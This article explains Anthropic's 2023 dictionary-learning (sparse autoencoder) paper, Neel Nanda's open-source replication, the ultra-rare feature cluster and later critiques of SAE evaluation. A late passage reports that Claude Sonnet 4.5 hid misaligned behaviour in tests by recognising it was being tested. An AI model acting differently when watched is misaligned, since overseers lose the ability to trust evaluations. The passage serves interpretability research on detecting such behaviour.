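# Neel Nanda's Open-Source Replication of Anthropic's 2023 Dictionary Learning Paper, and What It Shows About Outside Checks

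## What did Anthropic claim in October 2023, and what could an outsider check?

In October 2023 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published a method for splitting a small language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called these parts features and reported finding thousands of them in a layer with only 512 neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, repeated the core experiment on a different, openly available model and released the code, the trained weights and a tutorial. Both projects belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its components.

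### Neurons and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each block of a transformer contains an MLP layer, which passes every token's representation through a layer of neurons. Each neuron produces one number per token, called its activation. Working out what makes each neuron active mostly fails to explain the layer, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in Anthropic's small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic.

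Superposition is the hypothesis that the muddle arises because a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The state of a 512-neuron layer is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. At most 512 directions can be perpendicular to each other, so if the layer represents more features than that, some must overlap and interfere with each other. The interference does little harm if features are sparse, with only a few active on any one token. Many plausible features are very sparse. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Anthropic's training data.

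Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition by training them to have very few neurons active at once. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that four situations, A to D, are equally likely, that each calls for a different next token, and that the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training minimizes loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. The team therefore stopped trying to change the transformer and looked for the features after training.

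### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large set. Take an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, one per neuron, and an SAE with $m$ features. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\right)$$

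$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of $m$ feature activations and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_e$ is the direction used to detect one feature. The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets each feature's threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature below its threshold is off. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The SAE subtracts a learned baseline, $\mathbf{b}_d$, before encoding (the "pre-encoder bias") and adds it back at the end, so the features only represent departures from the baseline.

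Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the set $X$ of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\left(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\right)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Every column of $W_d$ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activations in $\mathbf{f}$ and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate.

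According to a remark below the paper's equations, the error term is in practice a mean over the vector's entries, while the penalty is a sum. With 512 neurons, someone replicating the work who took the formula literally and used Anthropic's value of $\lambda$ would get the balance between the two terms wrong by a factor of 512.

### What Anthropic reported

The team trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each had an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The team then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors from that layer. Most of the analysis concerns one run, A/1, with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead (active on none of 100 million examples) and 292 were ultra-rare (active on fewer than one token in a million). The team excluded both groups from later analyses. Four times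 during training, the team reset the weights of features that had stopped firing to fit inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Without this resampling, more features would have been dead.

Anthropic's researchers first support the method with a few features they picked because they were easy to test. One responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which it was active, and 98% where its activation was high. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron did the same job. The feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. These examples are convincing, but the researchers say they cherry-picked them, so the general claim depends on the scoring of a random sample.

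Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 groups of examples (activation intervals) drawn from the whole range from weak to strong activation, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples. The rubric gave up to 14 points for confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

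The difference is very large, but it comes from one rater, Jermyn, who had also helped write the rubric and had a stake in the outcome. Blinding only partly addresses this, because an experienced rater may well recognise a neuron from the unrelated contexts in which it activates. Two further tests did not depend on Jermyn. In the first, Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and used it to predict activations on new text, which worked better for features. In the second, Claude used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would promote, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. Outside raters later assessed other autoencoders. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons 32.6. The scales differ too much for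 a direct comparison, but features again scored higher, by what looks like a much smaller margin.

Interpretable features would be of limited use if they captured little of what the layer does. To measure this, Anthropic's researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the increase in the transformer's prediction loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. A/1's reconstruction avoided 79% of the increase caused by zeroing, a measure called "loss recovered". The largest run, with 131,072 features, reached 94.5%. The researchers think these percentages make the method look better than it is, because setting a layer to zero is an especially bad baseline.

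Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the features would appear in another model. For each feature in A/1, they found the most similar one in a matching SAE trained on transformer B. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the most similar pairs of neurons. But transformers A and B had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. "Towards Monosemanticity" calls this the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for. The result left open whether an SAE would find comparable features in a model that Anthropic had not built.

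In its forum summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic concluded from these results that the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large language models is one of engineering rather than science.

### What was open to inspection

Bricken and colleagues described their method in detail. An appendix gives advice for training SAEs, including the batch size, the number of steps and the resampling schedule. An online browser displays the features of 90 trained dictionaries, with the text that activates each feature and the tokens it promotes. The authors encourage readers to sort the features at random and score a sample themselves. They also trained on the Pile instead of Anthropic's internal data to make the experiments easier to reproduce.

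The paper does not link to code or weights for the transformers or the SAEs, and it mentions no plan to release them. An outsider could use the examples in the browser to dispute Anthropic's interpretation of a feature, but could not run new text through the model, switch a feature off or recompute the 79%. To test the claim by experiment, an outsider had to train an SAE from scratch on a transformer that was not Anthropic's.

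The published recipe was good enough for that. In a repository also titled *Towards Monosemanticity*, the GitHub user shehper trained a one-layer transformer of the same dimensions on another public dataset, then trained an SAE with 4,096 features, mostly following the appendix. About 7% of the features were dead, and 5% of the rest were ultra-rare. In A/1 the figures were 4% and 7%. The repository also shows features for French, German, Hebrew and LaTeX, among others, similar to those Anthropic had found.

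Outsiders had less access as the models grew. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and withheld the model's size and the units on some plots for safety and competitive reasons. To test those results in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) had to use public SAEs for the open model Llama 3.1 and assume that different models learn similar features. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering (changing a model's output by turning a feature up or down), but found steering fragile. Anyone who disputes that finding can attribute it to the change of model. The same objection applies in principle to every outside test of the 2023 paper, though outsiders can closely imitate its one-layer transformer, which was trained on public text.

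### The invited comment

Nanda had ties to the paper's authors before it was published. He had co-written *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with several of them, including Tom Henighan and Tom Conerly, and the acknowledgements list him among those who gave detailed feedback. The authors also invited comments from several external researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, an idea they took from the discussion articles of the machine-learning journal *Distill*. The paper includes one such comment, Nanda's, under the heading "Comments & Replications". He opens it by saying that the core results "seem to replicate", and gives a fuller account in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023).

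The arrangement let readers find the claim and an outside test of it on the same page, with working code to download. Contact with Bricken and colleagues probably also improved the test. They had advised Nanda, for example, to keep tokens from the same prompt out of the same training batch as far as possible. Such advice matters because, as they admit, nobody has a satisfactory measure of whether an SAE is working. If someone who had no contact with them had trained one and found nothing, it would have been hard to tell whether the claim was false or the training had gone wrong.

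Anthropic's involvement made the replication somewhat less independent. Its team chose whom to ask, from people who already knew the work and were presumably interested in it. Advice that helps a replication succeed can also pass on the original team's assumptions, including any wrong ones. Because Nanda had help, the result is poor evidence that the paper alone was enough to replicate the work; shehper's repository is better evidence for that. There is little sign that the relationship softened Nanda's verdict. In the comment that Anthropic printed, Nanda reported that more than half of his features were ultra-rare, compared with 7% in A/1, and that he could not explain them. Anthropic's team later discussed this observation in a research note on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

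### A parallel result

A second group had reached similar findings before the Anthropic paper came out. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, along with their code and SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models with several layers. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented the peer-reviewed version at the ICLR conference under the same title. The group worked mainly on the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads from and adds to. It also used tied weights, so the decoder matrix was the transpose of the encoder matrix.

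Cunningham and colleagues scored features automatically by having one language model describe a feature and another predict its activations from the description. Their features scored higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and the output of two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. The reconstructions also lost information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

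This work was separate in the ways that matter most, since it used different models, a different part of the network and separately written code. But the two groups knew of each other. Cunningham and colleagues thank Jermyn for feedback, Bricken and colleagues thank four of the five members of Cunningham's group, and both built on an earlier report on SAEs by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They may therefore share some blind spots, but neither was repeating the other's experiment, and no one had picked Cunningham's group to comment on Anthropic's claims. Bricken and colleagues also cite the group's results on deeper models as a reason to think that their own would generalise beyond a one-layer model, which is an easier case for the method because features affect the output almost linearly.

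The support was weakest for MLP layers, where Anthropic had made its claim. Cunningham and colleagues report "mixed success" there. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but so many others were dead that there were sometimes fewer live features than neurons, even though the method is meant to find more. They did not resample dead features, and they noticed that more features stayed alive when the encoder and decoder had separate weights. Anthropic used both resampling and separate weights, and Nanda adopted both when he trained an SAE on the MLP layer of an open model.

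## What did Nanda build, and which results held up?

Nanda trained his SAEs on gelu-1l, a small language model that anyone can load through TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research. It has one layer, like Anthropic's transformers, but four times as many neurons, a different activation function and different training text. Nanda gives the details in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*.

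| | Anthropic's run A/1 | Nanda's main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons in the MLP layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU (a smoothed ReLU) |
| Transformer's training text | 100 billion tokens of the Pile | 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code |
| SAE features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Features per neuron | 8 | 8 |
| Activation vectors for SAE training | about 8 billion | about 2 billion |
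| SAE batch size | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% |

Nanda did a conceptual replication, testing Anthropic's claim with different materials. A direct replication would have required Anthropic's transformer, which was not available. Success with different materials is stronger evidence, because it shows that the claim doesn't depend on one model or one company's code. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since any of the differences in the table might have caused it. Nanda's training was also much lighter. Each of his SAEs had four times as many features as A/1 but was trained on a quarter as many activation vectors, and a run took about 12 hours on a single A6000, a workstation GPU.

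Nanda shuffled the SAE's training data because tokens from the same text tend to have related activations, which makes a batch of neighbouring tokens repetitive. Anthropic's team took 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. Nanda did not have the disk space for this, since even 2 billion vectors of 2,048 numbers, at two bytes per number, fill about 8 terabytes. Instead, he kept a buffer of activations, shuffled it and drew training batches from it. Whenever the buffer was half empty, he refilled it from new prompts and shuffled again. Tokens from one prompt still landed in nearby batches, which Nanda thought might do some harm. He gives the buffer's size as 1.5 million prompts of 128 tokens, but that would take nearly 800 gigabytes, so he probably meant 1.5 million tokens (about 6 gigabytes).

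Nanda released two trained SAEs, the training code (which he called very rough) and a tutorial notebook that loads an SAE and shows how to interpret a feature. He also reported that his first few SAEs failed because the L1 penalty was too high, which left almost every feature dead. Someone who stopped there could easily have concluded that Anthropic's method did not work.

### Six features out of eight

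Nanda's evidence that the features were interpretable is thin. He looked at the first eight features outside the ultra-rare cluster, and six seemed to make sense. With a sample of eight, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share is 35% to 97%. The sample also covers only the 40% or so of features that were not ultra-rare. If three-quarters of those are interpretable, the SAE has about 4,900 interpretable features. If only 35% are, it has about 2,300, which is still slightly more than the number of neurons in the model.

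The example features resemble Anthropic's. One responded to headlines and other text in title case, and made capitalized tokens more likely. Another responded to a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and made the ending "'ll" more likely. A third was active on the token after "de", "se" or "le". Others each responded to a single token, such as "though" or an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark.

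Nanda made these judgements alone, knowing that he was looking at SAE features, and he did not score any neurons for comparison. His sample therefore cannot test Anthropic's central claim that features are more interpretable than neurons. It supports the weaker claim that an SAE can find interpretable features in a model Anthropic had not built. About 92% of the ordinary features drew on many neurons at once, so most were not just copies of single neurons.

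### What does 92% mean?

Nanda's 92% is loss recovered, the measure on which A/1 scored 79%. With $L$ for the transformer's prediction loss, the formula is:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss is 3.00 with the layer intact, 4.00 with the layer zeroed and 3.08 with the SAE. The SAE then recovers (4.00 − 3.08) / (4.00 − 3.00), or 92%.

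Replacing each neuron's activation with its average is a milder baseline than zeroing, but it still removes everything the layer computes about the particular text. Nanda found that this recovers 25%, which in the example would give a loss of 3.75. Against that baseline, the SAE recovers (3.75 − 3.08) / (3.75 − 3.00), or about 89%. The choice of baseline therefore makes little difference to Nanda's result, but it matters more for weaker SAEs. Anthropic did not report how much the average recovers in its model, but if it were also 25%, a score of 79% would fall to 72%.

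In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues mention informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. If a much smaller layer can score that high, an SAE with a high score may still miss a good deal of what the full layer does. The score is also hard to interpret without L0, the average number of features active on a token, because an SAE that uses more features at once can reconstruct more. Nanda gave no L0, and he used a different model and a larger dictionary, so his 92% does not show that his SAE was better than A/1.

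Another complication is that much of what the SAE learns to reconstruct has no effect on the loss. In gelu-1l, a matrix turns the layer's 2,048 activations into 512 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. (The proportion is the same in Anthropic's transformers, where 512 activations become 128 numbers.) An SAE may use features to represent those dimensions, and its errors there don't lower its score. Nanda realised only after training the SAE that it would probably have been better to train it on the matrix's 512 outputs.

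### The decoder bug

Nanda also disclosed that his training code mistakenly did not keep the decoder directions at length 1. Without that constraint, an SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. For example, a feature with activation 4 and a decoder direction of length 1.25 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with activation 5 and length 1, but its penalty is one-fifth lower.

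Anthropic's recipe keeps each decoder vector at length 1 in two steps. Before each update, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the vector, so that training does not push directly on the length. After the update, it resets the length to 1. Nanda implemented only the first step. That is not enough, because an update at right angles to a vector still makes it slightly longer. By Pythagoras, a vector of length 1 that moves sideways by δ ends up with length √(1+δ²). One such update hardly matters, but training on 2 billion activation vectors in batches of 4,096 takes almost 490,000 updates.

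Nanda found that the lengths had come to carry "some real signal", and warned that this may have affected his other results. The bug probably made the L1 penalty weaker and less even than he intended, which would let more features be active and improve the reconstruction. If so, it raised the 92% a little, but nobody can tell by how much from the figures Nanda reported. It is harder to see how the bug could have made uninterpretable features look interpretable.

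### The control that Nanda did not run

Nanda repeated the core of Anthropic's experiment but not most of its tests. He did not score features blind or with a language model, or train on a second transformer to see whether the same features appeared. He also did not vary the dictionary's size to study feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, Anthropic's SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A/1, with 4,096 features, had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

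The most important omission is a control with random weights. An SAE is trained only on activations, which reflect the text as well as anything the model has learned about it, so an interpretable feature might just be a pattern in the text. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer, which kept the same values but put them in a useless order. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

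Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The team could make little sense of the others and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides. However, when Claude predicted the features' activations from written explanations, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one, a result that appears only in an appendix.

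Anthropic's explanation is that single-token features are trivial to describe and predict, and the shuffled model had more of them. Without those features, the trained model's features scored higher and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. Human scoring also favoured the trained model, but it wasn't quite an independent check, because up to three of the 14 points depended on which tokens a feature promoted, and a shuffled model's features cannot earn those. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it means the automated test shows only that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, not that the transformer learned them.

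The same doubt applies to Nanda's sample. At least two of the features he listed respond to a single token, and he could not know how many such features an SAE would find in a shuffled gelu-1l.

### Later tests against random baselines

The problem was worse in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature.

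In the smaller models, features from the trained version scored higher than those from the random version, but in the largest model the scores overlapped. The team also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token, and the scores dropped almost to chance. So the test can be used to distinguish structure from noise, but it is poor at separating what the model learned from structure already in the text.

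Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things, but not in the random models. As Heap and colleagues say, the paper is therefore evidence against a common way of scoring features, not against the features themselves. They also write that automated scores had separated trained from random models effectively in Anthropic's one-layer experiment. But Anthropic's appendix reports a higher median score for the random model, so the 2025 finding departs less from the 2023 one than they suggest.

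Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the transformer. In one experiment, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, then checked which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reconstruction scores. Nanda's 92% is a different measure, but it does not rule out this problem either.

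Their second experiment used real activations from the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points did nearly as well as ordinary ones. A language model using written explanations correctly classified 87% of examples for the constrained SAEs and 90% for the ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts in the model by changing features, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

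These figures are less damning than they look. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that meets this threshold can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The constrained SAEs could therefore still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the gap widened. The editing score fell to around 0.6, and the variance explained fell from 85% to 58% for one type of SAE. So training does improve an SAE, but some of the standard tests barely reflect how much. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

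### Are the features useful?

Another way to test SAEs is to see whether they help with a task that matters for other reasons. Nanda went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tried this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, published the team's results in 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks" (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). They tested their detectors on datasets and jailbreaks not used to train them.

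The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new data, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than the probe, because it would be less able to rely on irrelevant details.

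The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These did significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, because the reconstruction had lost information that the task needed. An SAE can therefore recover most of a model's prediction loss and still leave out what a safety researcher is looking for.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), also with Nanda, looked for advantages in several other uses of SAEs with probes, such as spotting poor-quality data and spurious correlations, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team describes being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result more convincing.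 However, both projects mostly concern one family of tasks, in which the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it, so one would expect a supervised method to do well.

Nanda's view changed accordingly. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post published that December, his team at Google DeepMind wrote that they had hoped SAEs would make any activation interpretable, but felt that in the six months after Anthropic's paper they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had spent the time improving loss recovered at a given level of sparsity without knowing what score would be good enough, or for what purpose.

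Their example of what worked instead comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it could recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which partly suppressed this awareness. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did not beat this simple method, despite the effort that had gone into them.

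Both the team and Nanda still saw uses for SAEs. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called them "pretty great" for generating hypotheses about a model when researchers don't know what to look for. The team's examples include discovering that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and extracting a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-supervised, applies SAEs to text collections, for example to find how two datasets differ.

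Researchers were still using SAEs in this more modest way in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and introduced a version that works on whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In July, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used SAEs among several methods to examine models that researchers had deliberately trained to have odd habits. It used them on only one of its base models, a small version of Gemma 3, because few models have ready-made SAEs.

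## What did the replication find that the paper had not, and how was it explained?

About 60% of the 16,384 features in Nanda's SAE, or roughly 9,800, fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a separate group in a histogram of firing rates. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda reports that these features did not look interpretable and did little for the reconstruction. Removing them lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Bricken and colleagues had already described a similar group of ultra-rare features in an appendix. Nanda also found that almost all of his had the same encoder direction.

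Nanda averaged the encoder directions of the ultra-rare features and compared each one with the average. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 for 97.5% of them, versus about 0.02, which is typical of random directions. Features that detect nearly the same thing tend to fire together, and on one input 95% of the group, more than 9,000 features, were active at once. Their decoder directions had almost no similarity to one another, so on that input the SAE was adding thousands of unrelated vectors to its reconstruction.

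Nanda then trained a second SAE on the same transformer from a different random seed. It also had a group of ultra-rare features, and their average encoder direction had a similarity of 0.96 with that of the first SAE's group. To try to get rid of the group, he trained another SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to this direction, but a new group formed around a different direction.

He mostly failed to work out what the direction meant. The texts that activated it most strongly showed little pattern, and edits that seemed irrelevant to the meaning lowered the activation. The direction was not concentrated on a few neurons and did not match the layer's average activation.

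### Why 60% and 7% are not comparable

Nanda compared his 60% of ultra-rare features with the 7% in Anthropic's run A/1, but Anthropic's cutoff was one token in a million, a hundred times lower than his. By the end of training, most of Nanda's ultra-rare features fired between once in 32,000 tokens and once in 10,000, too often to count as ultra-rare under Anthropic's cutoff.

Nanda's cutoff would have worked just as badly on some of Anthropic's SAEs. In the A/16 run, Bricken and colleagues found two groups of features, one with firing rates centred on about one token in 10 million and the other on about one in 100,000. Almost all the features in the more frequent group were interpretable, yet many would have fallen below Nanda's cutoff. A more informative test is whether the firing rates form two separate groups, as they did in both projects. Anthropic also found that most features in its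 very wide SAEs were ultra-rare, so Nanda's majority of ultra-rare features was less unusual than the comparison with A/1 suggests.

### Artifact or property of the model?

Bricken and colleagues thought the ultra-rare features were an artifact of SAE training, not a real property of the transformer, though they had not found the cause. Nanda leaned toward thinking the features did reflect a real property, because a second seed had produced the same direction. In the comments on his post, he combined the two views, guessing that a quirk of SAE training was picking up some odd property of transformers.

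A reader who commented on Nanda's post suggested that the features were dying but not yet dead. If a feature does nothing useful, the L1 penalty pushes it to fire as rarely as possible. The best encoder direction for this leaves nearly all the data below the feature's threshold, so every useless feature's encoder would drift towards it, while nothing would push the decoder directions together. The few inputs that still activated the features would be those not yet pushed below the threshold, which would explain why Nanda saw no pattern in them. There could be several such encoder directions, so forbidding one would send the features to another.

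Nanda found this persuasive, and it accounts for most of what he saw. But the commenter also expected the ultra-rare features to keep getting rarer, and Nanda reported that they began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens. Every 120 million tokens, he reset all features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, but the ultra-rare features eventually passed this cutoff and were no longer reset.

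### Anthropic's explanation

In February 2024 Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic proposed a more specific mechanism. They found that the ultra-rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary features put similar weights on those neurons but also put weight on others.

The explanation turns on the pre-encoder bias, the baseline that the SAE subtracts before encoding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakly active neuron stays close to 0.01 on every token and that the SAE's baseline for it is 0.03. The encoder then receives about −0.02 from this neuron whatever the text. If a feature has a weight of 1 on each of 50 such neurons, together they contribute

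$$50 \times 1 \times (0.01-0.03) = -1.$$

If the feature's own bias is −0.5, the remaining neurons must now contribute more than 1.5 to activate it, instead of 0.5. Doubling the 50 weights would raise this threshold to 2.5. These weights can therefore act as an extra negative bias.

According to Templeton, Batson and Henighan, an ultra-rare feature is one that never developed a useful decoder direction. Whenever it fires, training reduces its activation by shrinking its weights on most neurons and increasing the weights that supply the negative bias. All features in an SAE share one baseline, so the ultra-rare ones end up with the same pattern of weights. A second SAE trained on the same transformer receives input from the same weakly active neurons, so its ultra-rare features develop a similar pattern. Their decoder directions stay scattered because none became useful. If this explanation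 is right, the features are an artifact of training, but the transformer determines their shared pattern of weights.

A detail from the commenter fits this account. In one of Anthropic's runs, the ultra-rare features had large negative biases of their own, but those in Nanda's released SAE did not. Such biases would have been unnecessary in Nanda's SAE if the weights on weakly active neurons had the same effect.

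Other details fit this explanation less well. Nanda does not say in his post whether his SAEs subtracted a baseline before encoding, although this may not matter much. His transformer uses GELU neurons, which output a small negative value when inactive (about −0.16 for an input of −1), so a near-constant input could exist without subtraction. For Anthropic's ReLU neurons, the mechanism works only if the baseline consistently differs from the neurons' average activation. If the two were equal, the neurons' contributions would average to zero over the data. Anthropic does not explain the cause of this difference in its note.

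The experiment with the forbidden direction also raises a difficulty for this explanation. If the shared direction matched the constant input exactly, forbidding it should have removed the extra bias completely. If the match was only 0.95, about 31% of the constant input would still have been available in other directions, which might be enough for a new group to form. The note doesn't explain the late rise in firing rates either. A drift in the baseline could have caused it by shifting the whole group at once, but nobody appears to have tested this on Nanda's SAEs. Anthropic confirmed some implications of its account on larger models and asked readers to treat the note as preliminary.

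Stronger evidence that a constant input can silence features comes from Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They split the input to a feature with encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$ into a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

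where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector. If the average is large compared with the variation around it, a feature pointing away from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ can never fire. With γ for the ratio of the two, their formula predicts almost no dead features from this cause at γ = 1 and about a third at γ = 10, when tested on 100,000 inputs. Starting the SAE's baseline at the centre of the activations cut the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a protein model.

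This is related to Anthropic's mechanism but doesn't test it. Simon and colleagues' features are dead before training starts, whereas training switches Anthropic's features off. The problem was also mild in language models, where the team could train SAEs with no dead features. Anthropic also already started its baseline near the centre of the data.

### Resampling and shuffling

Nanda suspected that simplifying Anthropic's resampling had given him so many ultra-rare features. Bricken and colleagues did all four resets in the first tenth of training. For each feature that had not fired in 12,500 steps, they picked an input with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on it. They scaled this input to length 1 and used it as the feature's new decoder vector. The new encoder vector pointed the same way but was a fifth as long as the average for live features, so that the feature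 would fire weakly at first and not disrupt the others.

Nanda gave the features new random weights. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to a typical input, so training had to move each feature to a useful direction before the L1 penalty pushed its activations to zero. He also kept resetting features late into training, which left the newest ones little time to train. He pointed out himself that his rule could also erase features that were rare but meaningful.

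In December 2023 Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, compared the two kinds of resampling on the same transformer, gelu-1l, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. Random re-initialization gave a slightly lower L0 but much lower loss recovered. Conmy judged resampling the second most important part of the recipe, after the number of features. The result agrees with Anthropic's finding that its method beat random re-initialization, and suggests that Nanda's shortcut hurt his SAEs. Conmy did not report how many features were ultra-rare under each method, so his comparison does not show that the shortcut caused the ultra-rare group.

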